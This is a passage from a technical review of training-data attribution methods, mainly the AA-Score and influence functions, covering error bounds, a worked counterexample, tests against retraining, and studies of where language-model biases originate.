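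Older methods usually rely on influence functions, which use the shape of the loss around the final weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example. These estimates can be inaccurate when training stops before convergence. *Unrolled differentiation*, a family of methods that includes the AA-Score, does not assume convergence because it follows a change through the whole training run, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. This is an advantage for a model trained in stages, because an early stage often stops well before convergence and the next one then changes the objective.

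The assumed update rule is more of a limitation. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, notes that developers train modern models with AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to scale the step for each weight. Skipping an update changes that average and therefore the size of later steps, an effect that the matrix M_k does not represent. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with handling momentum and weight decay at the level of stages, but finds that no earlier method of this kind handles AdamW's extra average for individual examples. It extends the approach to AdamW. The AA-Score would need a similar extension, with a third block for the squared gradients, to follow a typical language-model run exactly.

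### A one-parameter example

The derivation ends by adding up the effects of single steps, and this can introduce a large error. A small calculation, which is not in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, shows how.

A model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, and the behaviour of interest is the value of θ. The learning rate is 0.5, with no momentum or weight decay. A step towards a target a uses the loss ½(θ − a)², with gradient θ − a and Hessian 1, so each step moves θ halfway to the target. The first stage has two steps towards 2, and the second has one step towards 0.

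| Run | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Without step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Without step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Without steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true effect of the first stage is 0.75 − 0, or 0.75. (The before-and-after change across that stage is 1.5, twice as much, because the second stage undoes half of it.)

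Step 1 contributes 0.25 to the AA-Score, because it moved the weight by 1 and the two later steps each halve that difference. Step 2 also contributes 0.25, because it moved the weight by 0.5 and the one later step halves that. The AA-Score is therefore 0.5, only two-thirds of the true effect.

Both single-step estimates are correct. Leaving out either step alone lowers the final weight from 0.75 to 0.5. But without step 1, step 2 starts further from its target and moves the weight by more than its usual 0.25, which makes up for part of the missing step. The estimate for step 1 includes this compensation, which doesn't happen when the whole stage is left out, because step 2 is missing too.

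The interaction is easy to see in a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 if the run includes the corresponding step and 0 if it does not. The final weight is then

$$\theta_3 = 0.5\,s_1 + 0.5\,s_2 - 0.25\,s_1 s_2 .$$

A first-order approximation around the observed run, where both are 1, gives each step a slope of 0.25 and can't represent the product term. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe these single-step effects inconsistently, first as if the run skipped the stage's other steps and then as if it executed them. Their formula matches the second description. The first would not help, because each step would have an effect of 0.5 and the total would be 1.

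Adding the two displacements *before* propagating them gives the right answer. Together, steps 1 and 2 moved the weight by 1.5, and the remaining step halves this to 0.75. For any stage of consecutive steps, this joint estimate is

$$\hat d_K = M_{K-1}\cdots M_e\,(\xi_e-\xi_s),$$

where ξ is the weights and velocity together, s marks the start of the stage and e the first step after it. The term in brackets is the difference between two saved checkpoints. The calculation therefore needs no Hessians from inside the stage, which makes it cheaper as well as more accurate here. If the steps of a stage are scattered through the run, the same idea requires propagating each difference only through the steps that the counterfactual run still includes.

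The gap widens as the first stage gets longer. With n steps towards 2 followed by one step towards 0, the true effect is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, but the sum of the single-step effects is n/2ⁿ.

| Steps in first stage | True effect | Sum of single-step effects | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.156 | 0.969 |
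| 10 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

After ten steps, the model has learned almost everything it could from the first stage, yet the stage's summed score is close to zero. Removing any one of the ten steps would make little difference because the model would learn nearly the same thing from the other nine.

A learning rate of 0.5 is extreme for this loss, but many small steps can cause the same problem. Let r be the learning rate times the curvature times the number of steps in the stage. For small steps, the sum recovers about r/(eʳ − 1) of the true effect, which is 95% when r is 0.1, 58% when r is 1 and 3% when r is 5. Real networks have different curvatures in different directions, so the sum would be most accurate for what the model has only begun to learn in a stage. Cues that are common and easy to detect tend to produce high curvature in a linear model. If the same holds in a deep network,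 the AA-Score may understate a long stage's influence on the shortcuts that the model learned most thoroughly in that stage.

The AA-Score can also distort comparisons between stages. In the three-step run, the second stage lowers the final weight from 1.5 to 0.75, a true effect of −0.75. The score measures this effect exactly because the stage has only one step, but it understates the first stage's effect. The second stage therefore appears one and a half times as influential as the first, although the two effects are equally large. Adding the stages' effects also fails when either of two stages would have taught a shortcut alone. If each has an effect of zero, the score for both together is also zero, even though skipping both would remove the shortcut.

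### Earlier work on removing groups of examples

Estimating the effect of removing training examples raises the same difficulty. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that individual influences add up only because of the first-order approximation, and that the true effect of retraining need not be additive. Removing one of two near-duplicate examples seems to matter little while the other remains, so the sum of their influences underestimates the effect of removing both. Steps towards the same target behave in much the same way.

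Heo and colleagues add a term for the curvature of the behaviour. With d as the difference in weights and H_φ as the Hessian of the behaviour, the estimate becomes

$$\tau_S \approx \nabla\varphi^\top d - \tfrac12\, d^\top H_\varphi\, d .$$

The new term was tested on groups of similar examples in six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small image network. In all six, it improved the rank correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by actual retraining, by as much as 0.67. TracIn, an older method that also uses the training run, did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

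This correction would not fix the error in the one-parameter example, where the behaviour is the weight itself and has no curvature. That error comes from the estimated change in the weights. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) corrects that estimate by adding a term for how the removed examples depend on one another, but the estimates became unstable when Heo and colleagues tested the correction. For a stage of consecutive steps, the joint displacement needs no such term because the two checkpoints already contain the interaction.

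An estimate can be much too small and still rank cases correctly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that estimated group effects correlated well with true ones on real datasets even where the errors were large, although its theory showed that this need not hold in general. In the one-parameter example, the estimated effect on any behaviour proportional to the weight would be exactly two-thirds of the true effect. Estimates and true effects would correlate perfectly across such behaviours, so checking only correlations, as Zhang and colleagues do when they compare their scores with retraining, can't detect this kind of error.

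### The published error bound

Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of their estimate. It applies to the estimated difference in the weights and velocity at the end of training:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L\,D_S^2}{2\Lambda}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-t_1)} .$$

L limits how fast the Hessian can change as the weights move, and D_S is the total size of the updates in the stage. Λ limits how fast a difference between two runs can grow, so no step multiplies that difference by more than e^(ηΛ). The stage begins at step t₁ of K, and η is the highest learning rate.

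L matters because the estimate uses the curvature along the observed run to predict a run that passes through other weights. If the curvature is the same everywhere, this causes no error. Otherwise, the error grows with the square of the distance between the runs, so halving all the updates in a stage reduces the bound to a quarter.

The one-parameter example contradicts the bound as Zhang and colleagues state it. The Hessian in the example is always 1, so L and the bound are both zero. The other assumptions also hold, but the summed estimate is wrong by 0.25.

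Their appendix shows where the mismatch arises. To extend the proof from one step to a stage, Zhang and colleagues track how far apart the two runs are while the counterfactual run stands still. At each skipped step, they take the existing difference and add the new update:

$$d_{k+1} \approx d_k + (\text{update at step } k).$$

This is the joint displacement. The AA-Score formula instead multiplies the existing difference by M_k before adding the update, as if the counterfactual run still executed step k. The two versions differ by (M_k − I)d_k, which depends on the Hessian itself and not on how fast it changes, so a bound proportional to L can't cover the difference. The appendix's argument therefore supports a bound for the joint estimate, but not for the sum of single-step effects that Zhang and colleagues define as the AA-Score. For a single-step stage, the two estimates are identical.

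Even for the joint estimate, some details of the proof need repair. One inequality includes the learning rate as a factor, which is correct for the error in the weights but makes the bound too small for the error in the velocity. The form of the bound is therefore more trustworthy than its exact constant.

The bound also covers only the weights and velocity. Estimating a difference in behaviour from a difference in weights requires another linear approximation, which has its own error. Suppose the behaviour in the one-parameter example were the square of the weight. The true effect of the first stage would be 0.75² − 0, or about 0.56. The joint estimate of the weight difference is exactly right, but multiplying it by the gradient of 1.5 gives about 1.13, twice the true effect. The curvature term proposed by Heo and colleagues subtracts 0.56, which removes the error. A full remedy may therefore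 need both the joint displacement for the weights and a second-order term for the behaviour.

### Why early stages are the hardest to measure

The exponential factor in the bound grows with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. If ηΛ is 0.01, a difference can grow by about 1% per step. The factor is then about 7 for a stage that begins 100 steps before the end, but about 490 million for one that begins 1,000 steps before it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is most reliable for late stages and stable training. This makes attribution less useful in the debate over pretraining, which is the earliest stage and usually by far the longest.

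These figures describe a worst case that ordinary training may not approach. In the numerical example with momentum, the matrix can stretch some differences by a factor of 2.3 in a single step, and the bound allows for that much stretching at every step. But repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually shrinks every difference by about 5% per step. A huge bound is therefore weak evidence that the actual error is large.

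Experiments on real networks give a better idea of how runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, copied it partway through training and slightly altered one copy's weights. They then trained both copies on identical batches and measured how much the training loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or barrier, means the copies have settled into separate solutions.

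When Kwok and colleagues changed one weight at the very start of training, that was enough to produce a barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the network's initial scale produced any barrier. Early updates are therefore the hardest to attribute in practice as well as in theory, because a linear approximation around one solution can't be expected to predict the path of a run that ends in another. However, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, which again suggests that the bound overestimates later growth.

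In an unstable early phase, the true stage effect depends partly on chance. Skipping a few of the first updates could lead the run to a different solution, and which solution it reaches could depend on exactly which updates are skipped. The definition still gives one correct value for a given run, but that value may reflect chance more than what the model learned from the stage's data. A developer who wants to know whether the data is at fault would therefore have to repeat the comparison over several runs.

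Fine-tuning stages are more promising, because Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from random weights. More pretraining does not always help, though. When they fine-tuned BERT from three points in its pretraining, the most heavily pretrained version produced the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. Larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made their image networks more stable, while weight decay and Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, made them less stable. Stability against small changes is only a minimum requirement for estimating a stage's effect, because skipping an entire round of fine-tuning can move the weights much further than any of the changes in these experiments.

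## Can a stage's effect be estimated without retraining?

Researchers traced the behaviour of fine-tuned models to pretraining data several years before Zhang and colleagues proposed the AA-Score. The methods differ in whether they estimate the effect of removing one example or a whole stage, and in what the developer must have saved. The fairest way to test any of them is to leave out that example or stage, retrain, and compare the result with the estimate.

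### Influence functions across two stages

Ordinary influence functions, which are calculated from the final weights, fail when fine-tuning replaces the last layer, because the fine-tuned model can no longer compute the pretraining loss. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) handles this case by adding up two effects that removing a pretraining example has on the prediction. If the pretrained features are frozen during fine-tuning, the removal changes those features, and the new features change which last layer fits best.

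The case where fine-tuning changes every weight is harder. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point and pretraining would leave no trace. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert \theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2 ,$$

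where F is the fine-tuning loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. (They write the penalty without the factor of ½, which only rescales α.) For a single weight where F has curvature h, moving the pretrained value by some amount moves the fine-tuned value by α/(h + α) times as much. A shortcut that the fine-tuning data never touches has h = 0, so it carries over in full. With a higher curvature, less of it remains.

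This agrees with the two-weight model of fine-tuning, except that it omits the number of training steps. In that model, 35% of the shortcut weight remains after ten steps with a random cue and 0.5% after fifty. A developer would have to set α to 0.54 to match the first figure and 0.005 to match the second. The penalty stands in for early stopping, and the method does not determine how strong it should be.

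Chen and colleagues tested the method by removing one pretraining example at a time and retraining both stages. They pretrained small image networks on two CIFAR-10 classes (birds and frogs) or four handwritten digits, then fine-tuned them on the remaining classes. When the pretrained features were frozen during fine-tuning, the estimated and true changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on the digits. When every layer was trainable, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.40. Leaving out the curvature, the computationally demanding part of the calculation, reduced the correlation on the digits to 0.17. Removing the tenth of the pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy only from 58.15% to 58.36%, compared with 58.08% after removing a random tenth.

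They also found that pretraining examples had less estimated influence after more fine-tuning. When they tripled both the fine-tuning examples and the number of steps, the average size of the scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

### Tracing facts in large language models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the method to language models with up to three billion weights. Their score for a pretraining example z and a question x is

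$$\nabla m(x,\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where m measures the behaviour, ℓ is the pretraining loss and the two H matrices are the Hessians of the two stages. Reading from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient of the pretraining example, converts it into a change in the pretrained weights, then into a change in the fine-tuned weights, and finally into a change in behaviour. Bao and colleagues drop a constant factor of α because they only want to rank examples. The scores therefore show which text mattered more, but not how much the model would change without it.

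The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store, so Bao and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each weight matrix separately and describes its curvature through the typical inputs to the matrix and the typical gradients at its output. For a matrix with d inputs and p outputs, it stores d² + p² + dp numbers. That is 3 times the number of entries in the matrix if it is square, and 5.25 times if one side is four times as long as the other. The developer needs these numbers for both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model but doesn't need a record of the training run, so the method works on published models.

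To test it, Bao and colleagues gave BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned version of the language model BLOOM-560m, questions such as "Where was X born?" They then used each method to search several hundred candidate sentences for those containing the answer. With small damping (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸), the multi-stage function ranked the right sentences higher than word matching, gradient similarity and an ordinary influence function did, though its results were still far from perfect. Damping is a constant added to the curvature matrix so that it can be inverted. At 10⁻⁴, it outweighed the curvature, and the three gradient-based methods performed about equally.

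A sentence that contains a fact isn't necessarily where the model learned it, so this benchmark doesn't test the counterfactual. The model also had the right answer among its top three guesses for only 46% of the questions, so in many cases there was little knowledge to trace. The difference between relevance and cause shows in an example from a larger model, dolly-v2-3b, which answered that fortune cookies come from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that they are *not* a tradition there and describes a similar biscuit from nineteenth-century Kyoto.

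### Following each example through the run

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead ask what would happen if one example were missing from the particular training step that used it. An ordinary influence function gives two copies of an example the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. Their method, Data Value Embedding (DVEmb), gives each copy its own:

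$$\text{DVEmb}_t(z) = \eta_t\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{K-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

The part on the right is the change that example z made to the weights at step t, and the product propagates that change through all later steps. This calculation is nearly the same as the one behind the AA-Score, including the final dot product with a test example's gradient, but it applies to single examples and leaves out momentum and weight decay.

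Wang and colleagues avoid computing Hessians by approximating them with gradients that the training run produces anyway. They can then work backwards from the last step:

$$\text{DVEmb}_t(z) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z) - \eta_t\sum_{k>t}\sum_{z'\in B_k}\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_k,z')^\top\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)\big)\,\text{DVEmb}_k(z'),$$

where B_k is the batch at step k. Each later example with a similar gradient takes away some of the earlier one's influence. Suppose that training has two steps with a learning rate of 0.5, and that both examples have the same gradient g, of length 1. The later example has the value 0.5g, and the earlier one has 0.5g − 0.5 × 0.5g = 0.25g. If the two gradients were perpendicular, the earlier example would keep its full 0.5g.

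Storage is the main burden of DVEmb, because the method needs a gradient for every example at every training step. Wang and colleagues compress each gradient to about a thousand numbers. The stored data took up 171 GB for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, when it was trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. An efficient influence function needed almost the same space, but DVEmb's values were about 16 times as fast to compute from the saved gradients.

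When single examples were removed from a small digit classifier's training data and the classifier was retrained, DVEmb ranked the examples' effects well, while the ordinary influence function ranked them very poorly. The classifier was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, as DVEmb's formula assumes. For models trained with Adam, Wang and colleagues use the same formula as an approximation.

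In the Pythia run, batches from a brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model, batches from a long stretch afterwards had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the middle stretch partly to later batches from which the model learns much the same things, so removing one batch matters little while the others remain. The low scores therefore don't show that the whole stretch could be skipped. Summing such scores over a long stage can greatly understate what the model would lose without that stage, as the AA-Score does in the one-parameter example.

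### Tests against retraining

Zhang and colleagues compared the AA-Score with actual retraining in runs of three stages. They also adapted DVEmb to stages by adding up its scores for all the examples in a stage. The starting point was always a pretrained model:

- **CelebA:** a ResNet-18 learned to recognise blond hair from a different set of 1,000 pictures in each stage.
- **CivilComments:** Gemma 3, a language model from Google, learned to detect toxicity from comments with the identities "Christian", "black" and "male", in that order.
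- **Chest X-rays:** a DenseNet-121, another standard image network, learned to recognise an enlarged heart from 1,000 American, 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Vietnamese X-rays. Only its last layer was trainable.

The figures are correlations between the estimated effects and the true ones, which they found by retraining without the stage.

| Dataset | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
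| CelebA | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The AA-Score did better than DVEmb in eight of the nine comparisons. All these runs used momentum, which DVEmb ignores, so the AA-Score should have some advantage. In similar tests on handwritten digits, the two methods performed almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.946 and 0.942.

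For a single stage, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much it changed the log-probability of the label for each test picture or comment, then correlate these estimates with the changes found by retraining. Chen and colleagues compute their correlation over pretraining examples, removing a different example each time, so their 0.40 and the 0.97 here measure different things.

A high correlation means that the score can be used to identify which test examples a stage helped most and least, but not whether the stage helped overall. Suppose a stage raised the log-probability for three pictures by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimates were −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The correlation would be 1, but the estimates would wrongly indicate that the stage lowered the log-probability for two of the pictures. A developer who wants to know which of several stages caused a problem has to compare their average effects,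 and these correlations don't show whether the score estimates those accurately.

High correlations may also be easier to reach when there are only two labels. If skipping a stage makes a model more likely to label any comment toxic, the log-probability of the right label rises for toxic comments and falls for harmless ones. An estimate that captured only this overall shift could correlate strongly with the actual changes. DVEmb's results on CelebA show that a high correlation isn't guaranteed, but comparing the methods with such a crude estimate would make the reported correlations easier to judge.

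### Whether early stages are hardest to estimate

The error bound for the AA-Score implies that the effects of early stages should be the hardest to estimate, because a difference between two runs has more time to grow. The CelebA results fit this, with the correlation rising from 0.55 to 0.84 across the stages. On CivilComments, the first stage was the least accurate and the other two were about equal. The X-ray results contradict the prediction, because the last stage had by far the lowest correlation. This was true on each country's test pictures separately (0.73 on the American, 0.68 on the Spanish and 0.81 on the Vietnamese).

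One reason may be that only the last layer could change. Fitting a single layer is much more stable than training a whole network, so differences between two runs are less likely to grow over later stages. That would explain why the effects of the early X-ray stages were easy to estimate, but not why the last stage's effect was hard to estimate.

No training follows the last stage, so later growth can't cause the error there. That error must come from adding up the effects of single steps, from treating the change in behaviour as linear, or from other approximations in the calculation. Zhang and colleagues don't say which. The order of the stages was also fixed, so the Vietnamese X-rays might have been hard to estimate in any position. Running the stages in a different order would settle this.

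In practice, developers don't need to estimate the last stage's effect, because they can measure it exactly, without retraining, by testing the checkpoint saved before that stage began. Three of the nine correlations, including the best result on CelebA, are for this stage.

None of the tests covers pretraining. "Stage 1" is the first round of fine-tuning on a model that others had already pretrained, and Kwok and colleagues found such models far more stable than new ones. The results are good evidence that the AA-Score can follow short rounds of fine-tuning, but we don't yet know whether it could estimate the effect of a long pretraining stage.

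Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effects of shorter, 20-update stages for models and datasets of various sizes. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for ResNets on CelebA and from 0.87 to 0.99 for Pythia models on CivilComments, with no clear trend by size. For the ResNet-34, for example, the correlation was 0.96 with 2,000 pictures, 0.76 with 4,000 and 0.96 with 8,000, which suggests that a single result can be quite far off by chance.

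### Costs compared with retraining

The AA-Score requires two extra tasks. During training, the program must save gradients and the optimiser's state, a process called logging. After training, it must carry each step's effect forward to the final model, one layer at a time to limit the size of the matrices. The table gives the times in seconds for 8,000 training examples. The Pythia models were trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, or adapters.

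| Model | Normal training | Training with logging | Attribution afterwards | Equal stages needed before retraining costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 824 | 2,903 | 820 | 9 |
| ResNet-34 | 907 | 5,538 | 1,610 | 15 |
| Pythia-70M, adapters | 104 | 120 | 181 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M, adapters | 979 | 1,049 | 1,497 | 5 |

Across all dataset sizes, logging made training take about 3 to 6 times as long for the ResNets, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long for the Pythia models. When every layer of a small network is trainable, writing data to disk takes up most of the time. A run with adapters has little to write, since few weights are trainable (only 788,000 for Pythia-410M in these tests).

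The last column is calculated from these times and casts doubt on the usual claim that retraining takes too much compute. A developer with N equal stages and a checkpoint before each can retrain without each stage in turn using the equivalent of (N − 1)/2 extra training runs, because each retraining starts from the relevant checkpoint. For three stages, that is one extra run. The AA-Score takes the equivalent of 6.9 extra runs for the ResNet-34 and 1.6 for Pythia-410M. At this scale, retraining takes less compute when there are only a few stages, and its result is exact. The AA-Score is more useful when there are many stages, or when the developer wants to try different ways of dividing the run without training again each time.

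The computing resources needed grew roughly in line with the number of examples and the size of the model, and every test fitted on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Zhang and colleagues consider applying the method to large commercial models an open problem. They suggest scoring only some of the weights, such as the last layer or the adapters, but this would miss any part of a shortcut that lies in the other weights.

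The need for a recorded run is a more basic obstacle, especially for pretraining.

| Method | Effect it estimates | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage influence function | Removing one pretraining example | The weights after each stage, and data from both |
| DVEmb | Removing one example from one step | A compressed gradient for every example at every step |
| AA-Score | Skipping any set of updates | Gradients, optimiser state and settings for every step |

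Someone who downloads a pretrained model usually gets only its final weights. They could use a multi-stage influence function if the pretraining data is public, but they could calculate the AA-Score only for their own fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues mention that the missing run might be reconstructed from major checkpoints, but they have not tested this.

### Harmful examples in every batch

The AA-Score measures the effect of a whole batch, so it can't separate the effects of the examples within it. Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with a backdoor attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When each batch contained either only poisoned pictures or only clean ones, the scores clearly distinguished the poisoned batches, which had positive effects on test pictures with the attacker's chosen label and negative effects on the rest. When the poisoned pictures were spread over all the batches,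 the scores no longer clearly distinguished the batches. They recommend methods that score individual examples, such as DVEmb, for cases like this.

Most spurious correlations are closer to the second case. Developers normally shuffle their data, so blond women and dark-haired men appear throughout a run on CelebA, and the network learns the same link between gender and hair from every slice. Some slices may have a larger effect because of their timing or a chance imbalance, but removing them would leave the correlation in the rest of the data. The AA-Score is better suited to cases where the correlation entered with a particular dataset, such as when only one round of fine-tuning uses skewed pictures.

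### Influence that changes sign

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that an example can improve a model's performance on another example early in training and worsen it later. A method that adds up contributions over the whole run may then give a small total for an example that had large effects at both times.

Their measure of influence, which they calculate at many checkpoints, is

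$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\big),$$

where the covariance is taken over many sets of weights w near the checkpoint. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one should reduce the loss on the other, so negative values mean that it helps.

The theory predicts that influence changes most when a model is moving from one solution to another. If a share π of the sampled weights is from the new solution, the difference between the solutions adds π(1 − π)ab to the covariance, where a and b are the changes in the two losses. For changes of 2 and 1, this term is 0.18 when π is 0.1 and 0.5 when π is 0.5. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and can temporarily reverse the sign of the influence.

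Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Early on, training on the dog example improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. Later it made those predictions worse, because the network was learning how mammals and birds differ.

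Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern of changes in the sparrow's loss over time. The covariance measure matched this pattern closely partly because Lee and colleagues displayed the settings that agreed best with retraining. But the change of sign appears in the retrained networks even without the covariance measure. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes at different points in training, and the effects on the cat were largest at about the times the influence measure had indicated.

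Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa. Later, as the model learned to tell them apart, learning one kind began to interfere with learning the other. The researchers didn't check this reversal by retraining, but they did show that timing matters for another skill, continuing a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Giving such sequences more weight just as the model began to learn the skill sped up learning more than doing so beforehand.

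This evidence concerns the model's behaviour *during* training, whereas a stage effect concerns the final model. In the test with brief removals, Lee and colleagues measured the loss only during the 100 passes without the dog. If later training erases an early effect, a total near zero is correct for the final model. Lee and colleagues accept that such totals may be accurate, but object that they can hide when and how an example mattered.

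The objection is more serious for multi-stage influence functions, which evaluate each pretraining example only at the final pretrained weights and so miss its earlier role entirely. The AA-Score gives each stage its own total, but opposite effects can still cancel within a stage. If the first half of a fine-tuning round strengthens a shortcut and the second half weakens it equally, the round's score is zero. A developer can check for this by dividing the stage more finely, using the step-by-step effects already computed. To find shortcuts that appeared and later vanished, they would also have to estimate effects on intermediate checkpoints, which DVEmb can do with little extra computation if the developer has saved them.

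## Do biases in language models begin in pretraining or later?

The tests of the AA-Score did not cover pretraining, and few researchers can afford to pretrain a large language model twice. Researchers have therefore used cheaper methods to find where a model's biases begin. They swap the fine-tuning data of two models, measure a bias at checkpoints saved throughout training, or move internal activations between a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and its fine-tuned version. They have also studied different kinds of bias, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

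### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is the framing effect, where a treatment seems better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. They tested 32 such biases by giving each model a neutral question and a version with a cue meant to trigger the bias. For example, one neutral question asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and the version with the cue first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model errs in the direction people usually do.

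Itzhak and colleagues tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers then treated each tuned model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. The points should cluster by pretrained model if pretraining determines the biases, and by instruction dataset if the instruction data does.

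| Models grouped by | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and 0 means no grouping. In this comparison, only the grouping by pretrained model was clearly better than chance. When the researchers used a separate score for each test scenario, both groupings were better than chance, but pretraining still had the larger effect.

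Pretraining therefore matters more than instruction data in this experiment, but neither explains most of the variation. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, compared with 4% for instruction data. Much of the remaining variation is noise. For OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2, for example, the status-quo bias score was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27, depending on the seed.

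OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, which may explain part of the apparent effect of pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues therefore also compared six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose designs are much more similar. The models again grouped by pretraining, so differences in architecture and size are less likely to be the whole explanation.

The 32 biases differ in some ways that their average does not show. The scores below are averages over three seeds. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

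| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two biases follow the pretrained model, while loss aversion follows the instruction data. With 32 biases and so much noise, a few such exceptions could arise by chance.

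The scores before tuning also complicate the conclusion. On belief bias with valid arguments, base OLMo scored 0.04 and base T5 scored −0.03, while the developers' tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Instruction tuning was the last stage, so these differences, −0.36 and +0.53, are its stage effects. Skipping it would have removed nearly all of the observed bias in both models.

Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and tuning brings out, which would account for the opposite directions of the effect in the two models. But the base models may also have scored near zero for bias because they could hardly do the task, and a model that answers almost at random can't show much bias even if it has learned one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, they scored 28.6% and 23.0%.

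### Following a bias through the checkpoints

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that models assign to sentences, which works even early in training. They measured social biases at more than 780 checkpoints, including many from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. One of their benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs for which

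$$\frac{\log P(\text{stereotype})}{\text{length}} > \frac{\log P(\text{alternative})}{\text{length}},$$

where length is the number of bytes in the sentence. The table follows the 1-billion-weight model. Its last column comes after a shorter phase of training on selected data, called mid-training, and three kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

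| Type of stereotype | Untrained | After 6.8% of pretraining | End of pretraining | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
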